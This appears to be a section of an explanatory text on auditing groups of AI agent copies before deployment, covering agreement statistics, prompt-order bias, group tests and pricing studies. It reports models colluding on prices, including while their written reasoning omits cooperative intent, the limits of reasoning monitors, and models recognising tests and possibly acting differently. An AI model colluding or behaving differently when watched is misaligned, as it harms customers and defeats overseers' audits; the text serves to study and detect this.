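Before first launching a model, a deployer needs to find out which outcome its copies will settle on, and before switching to a new version, whether that outcome will change. Asking one copy what it would do reveals little, because the outcome depends on how the answers of many copies fit together. An audit can start by asking copies separately, since those answers are easy to collect, and then test whole groups and vary the conditions.

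### Sampling many answers

Take the 20 copies from the last section, which must all save their results in one format. The deployer sends the real prompt to 50 fresh copies that can't see one another's answers. Suppose 40 choose CSV and 10 choose JSON. Each CSV answer matches 39 others, each JSON answer matches 9 others, and every answer has 49 possible partners, so the estimated agreement rate is

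(40 × 39 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49) = 0.67.

Ballestero and colleagues used this estimator. Adding the squares of the two shares gives 0.68, which is slightly too high because it also counts each answer as a match with itself. The error is larger in small samples. For example, with four CSV answers and one JSON answer, the squares still add up to 0.68, but only 60% of the pairs match.

The figure of 0.67 is rough. Skorski (2020), in *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator*, bounds the estimator's variance with one term that shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, n, and another that shrinks with n². For 50 answers like these the first term dominates, and the standard error is about

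2 × √((Σp³ − (Σp²)²) / n),

where p is the share of each answer. This comes to 0.07, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.81. With 200 answers the margin of error falls from 13 percentage points to 7, and getting it down to 5 takes about 350. Busa-Fekete and Syed (2025), in *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability*, point out that the sample needed for a given precision doesn't depend on how many different answers are possible. An open question about file names therefore needs no larger sample than a choice between two formats. They also describe a test that checks the result after every answer and stops once the agreement rate clearly differs from a required value. This saves calls when copies fall far short.

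Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, but each answer appears in 49 of them, so treating the pairs as separate observations would give a margin of error that is far too small, under 3 points. Ballestero and colleagues avoided this by resampling the answers themselves 10,000 times and leaving out pairs that matched an answer with itself.

Even if all 50 copies chose CSV, the true rate of other answers could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, all 20 copies in a batch would match only 30% of the time. To be 95% confident that batches will match at least 95% of the time, the deployer would need nearly 1,200 answers, all CSV, so it is easier to use software that rejects other formats.

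### Reordering and renaming the options

Copies may favour an option because of its position or label, so the deployer should vary both. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used 12 versions of each prompt, combining three pairs of letters as labels for the two options, both ways of assigning each pair, and both orders of listing the options.

Foster's game gives one player more for matching the other's choice and the other player more for differing, so its only equilibrium is mixed. In the simplest version of the game, each player should choose each option half the time. Gemma 4, playing the matching role and reasoning before it answered, chose the first option on the list in all 1,440 answers, so two copies that read the same version of the prompt would have agreed every time. Each option came first in half the prompts, so the pooled answers split exactly in half and look like fair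 coin tosses, with an agreement rate of 50%.

Names can have the same effect. In a harder version, where Gemma 4 played the other role and answered without reasoning, it chose one of the two options 40% of the time overall, which suggests that two copies would agree 52% of the time. But that option's share ranged from 2.5% to 97.5% across versions of the prompt. Foster's figures imply that two copies given the same prompt would have agreed about 81% of the time on average.

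If the deployer's software gives every copy the same list, the deployer should estimate agreement within each version and then average the results. If it shuffles the list separately for each copy, the deployer should use the pooled figure. Some names, such as CSV, have a meaning and can't be swapped, but a deployer can always change their order and can usually rename servers.

### Choosing the benchmarks

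If copies must choose the same one of two formats, an agreement rate of 0.67 is better than chance, since coin tosses would give 0.50. If copies must use different servers, the same rate is worse than chance.

Next, the deployer compares the copies' choices with the equilibria. Copies that choose CSV 80% of the time are not in equilibrium, because a copy facing such a partner would do better by always choosing CSV. These copies get 0.35 on the score that Sinishaw and colleagues used, where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. The deployer now knows that the copies share a habit and that about two-thirds of the possible improvement remains.

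An audit also needs a benchmark for sampling error. When Foster gave models a tool that returned random numbers, Claude Haiku 5.5's choices differed from the equilibrium by 2.2 percentage points on average. A player following the equilibrium perfectly would have differed by 1.9 points in a sample of that size, so Haiku did about as well as possible. Gemma 4 differed by 19 points, while a perfect player would have differed by about 1 point.

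Human behaviour can be a misleading standard. When Foster raised one of the matching player's prizes, all six models, reasoning without the tool, chose the option with that prize at least 95% of the time. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people chose it too. The equilibrium share is still 50%, because an opponent can exploit anyone who always goes for the larger prize.

### Testing whole groups

If copies choose once and in isolation, the deployer can calculate what a group will do. If each of 20 copies chooses CSV with probability 0.8, all 20 choose it about 1% of the time. Once copies can see or affect one another, the deployer has to run groups of the size it plans to launch. Sinishaw and colleagues found that success in pairs didn't carry over to teams, and Flint and colleagues found that the effect of group size varied from model to model. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues,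 2026) found that results from pairs closely predicted rule-breaking cooperation in groups of up to 16 copies but understated it in most larger groups.

In these tests, each group counts as one observation, however many copies it contains. If ten groups all settle on CSV, the chance that the next group settles on something else could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 groups that all settle on CSV.

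Simulation can reduce the number of real groups a deployer has to run. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) notes that researchers can often read a system's structure from its code but have to measure how the models respond. A deployer can use those measurements to simulate large groups, as Flint and colleagues did, and run a few real groups as a check. The measurements should present the record exactly as the finished system will. The 2026 paper warns that a model may respond differently to a count, a percentage and a story about a named person, even when all three convey the same fact.

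### Changing one thing at a time

Next, the deployer changes one sentence of the message that all copies read and repeats the tests. A sensible-looking sentence can have a large effect, as the traffic warning did. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, a study of simulated pricing, the researchers added a reminder that lower prices may attract a competitor's customers. Claude Haiku 4.5's collusion index fell from 0.72 to 0.02 with two sellers, but rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with three. Each figure averages only three runs, and both differences could be due to chance. A deployer who ran only one test before and after the change could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

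The model version comes next, and here the agreement rate alone isn't enough. Suppose 40 of 50 old copies choose CSV and 10 choose JSON, while 10 of 50 new copies choose CSV and 40 choose JSON. Both versions have an agreement rate of 0.67, but an old copy and a new one agree only

(40 × 10 + 10 × 40) / (50 × 50) = 32%

of the time. The deployer should therefore keep the answers themselves and compare them across versions. It should also run mixed groups in the proportions it expects during the changeover.

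Changing one thing at a time shows which change mattered, but it can miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. The traffic warning affected some models far more than others, so the deployer should test each new sentence on every model version it plans to run.

Payoffs may also change how copies use their tools. In Foster's game, Gemma 4 asked for a random number in 98% of its decisions when the payoffs favored neither option, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. A deployer who tested the tool only on evenly balanced choices would have concluded that copies use it reliably.

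### Reporting who bears the cost

An average can hide one group's gain at another's expense, as the average trip did when people shared the roads with agents. The deployer should therefore report results separately for each role, each client and anyone else the copies affect.

Prices need this most, because the collusion index counts only the sellers' profits. In the market with four firms from the section on pricing, a standard formula gives customers' total benefit, meaning what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay:

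0.25 × ln(1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)).

| Price all four charge | Collusion index | Profit of all four firms | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| 2.05 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3.00 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

When the price rises from the competitive level to the monopoly level, customers lose 0.66 and the firms gain only 0.48. At a price of 3.00, customers have lost nearly all their surplus, yet the index is negative, which looks like fierce competition.

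Predictable copies can also hurt the client they act for. To estimate the harm, Foster randomly split each model's answers into two halves, using one to find an opponent's best reply and the other to measure what that reply earned. Using the same answers for both would have exaggerated the gain. Even when the models had the random-number tool, opponents of four of the six could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. For the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

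### Whether reading the reasoning is enough

Running hundreds of groups is expensive. Copies often write out their reasoning before they act, so a deployer or regulator could read that instead if it revealed which outcome the copies were heading for. *Faithful yet Collusive*, from September 2026, examined whether it does when copies set prices. Nine models each competed against their own copies for 300 rounds in markets with two sellers, and eight of them did the same in markets with three.

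They measured faithfulness in two ways. For structural faithfulness, another model listed every claim about cause and effect in a seller's reasoning, such as "the rival's price affects my sales". The researchers then tested which past prices, sales and profits helped predict later ones, and scored how well the claims matched the results, with 1 meaning a complete match. For intent, they used keywords to classify each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified each price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above and neutral if it was close. The intent gap is 0 if reasoning and prices fall into the three categories in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no category in common.

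These are the averages with two sellers:

| Model | Collusion index | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
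| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The researchers found no significant relation between collusion and structural faithfulness. They report a rank correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.43), where −1 would mean that more collusive models were always less faithful. But the averages in the table give +0.50, and leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises this to +0.95, so the result depends largely on one model. With nine models, only a correlation beyond about 0.7 in either direction would be significant, so a fairly strong relation is still possible.

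For three sellers, the researchers compared which rivals each seller mentioned with which rivals' prices helped predict its own. The correlation with collusion was 0.25 (p = 0.083). That p-value fits a calculation over all 48 runs, which treats each model's six runs as independent. A correlation of this size across only eight models would be far from significant.

Each model's average comes from six to ten runs with two sellers and six with three, split evenly between two prompts. That is sometimes too few runs to tell whether a market was collusive. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's three runs with three sellers under the first prompt averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.69.

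The evidence for GPT-5 is stronger. Its ten runs with two sellers gave similar results, and profits were above the competitive level in more than 99% of rounds. This one case is enough to show that a model can accurately describe what drives its prices and still keep them high.

The paper's subtitle makes the stronger claim that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. The researchers didn't test a monitor, and some of their results suggest otherwise. When the Claude models colluded, their reasoning generally included a stated intention to cooperate, so a person reading it could have noticed. The same reader would have missed Mistral 7B, which earned more than the competitive profit in 93% of rounds under one prompt without using any cooperative language.

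The measures also work poorly when prices have settled. Two sellers that both keep charging the monopoly price count as neutral, because neither is above or below the other. A price that never moves also leaves a prediction test with no variation to predict, which may explain part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's low structural score.

Foster found a different gap between reasoning and choice. Each of 48 sampled replies from three models worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single option, so an auditor who checked only the mathematics would have approved all of them. One reply, from Gemma 4, explained the choice with the words "But since I have to pick one".

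Reasoning is more useful for suggesting tests. If a seller writes that it is keeping its price up to avoid a price war, the deployer can show fresh copies a rival that has just cut its price and record what they do. *Faithful yet Collusive* recommends this kind of test alongside checks on actual prices.

### What an audit can miss

A deployer can test its own copies but usually doesn't know how many copies other firms run, or with what instructions. It can test them against a range of made-up rivals, but after launch they may meet a mix it never tried. Foster notes that an opponent who has learned to exploit one firm's agent may also be able to exploit another firm's copies of the same model.

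Testing can also miss rare situations. If 300 tests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100 failures a day in a system that makes 10,000 joint decisions daily. Some situations, such as a server failing while half the copies still have the old list, may not come up in testing unless the deployer thinks to stage them.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the results don't show whether they make it unprompted or act on it.

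The evidence is mixed on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which such thoughts had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this awareness the blind spot of any behavioural test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

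A payoff table with two options called J and F probably looks like a test to any model that has read about game theory. Real prompts and files look less like one. After launch, the deployer can also calculate the agreement rate from its logs, using cases where several copies faced the same choice during ordinary work. If that rate differs from the audit's, the copies may have recognised the test, or the real tasks may simply have been different. In either case, the deployer should rely on the logs.
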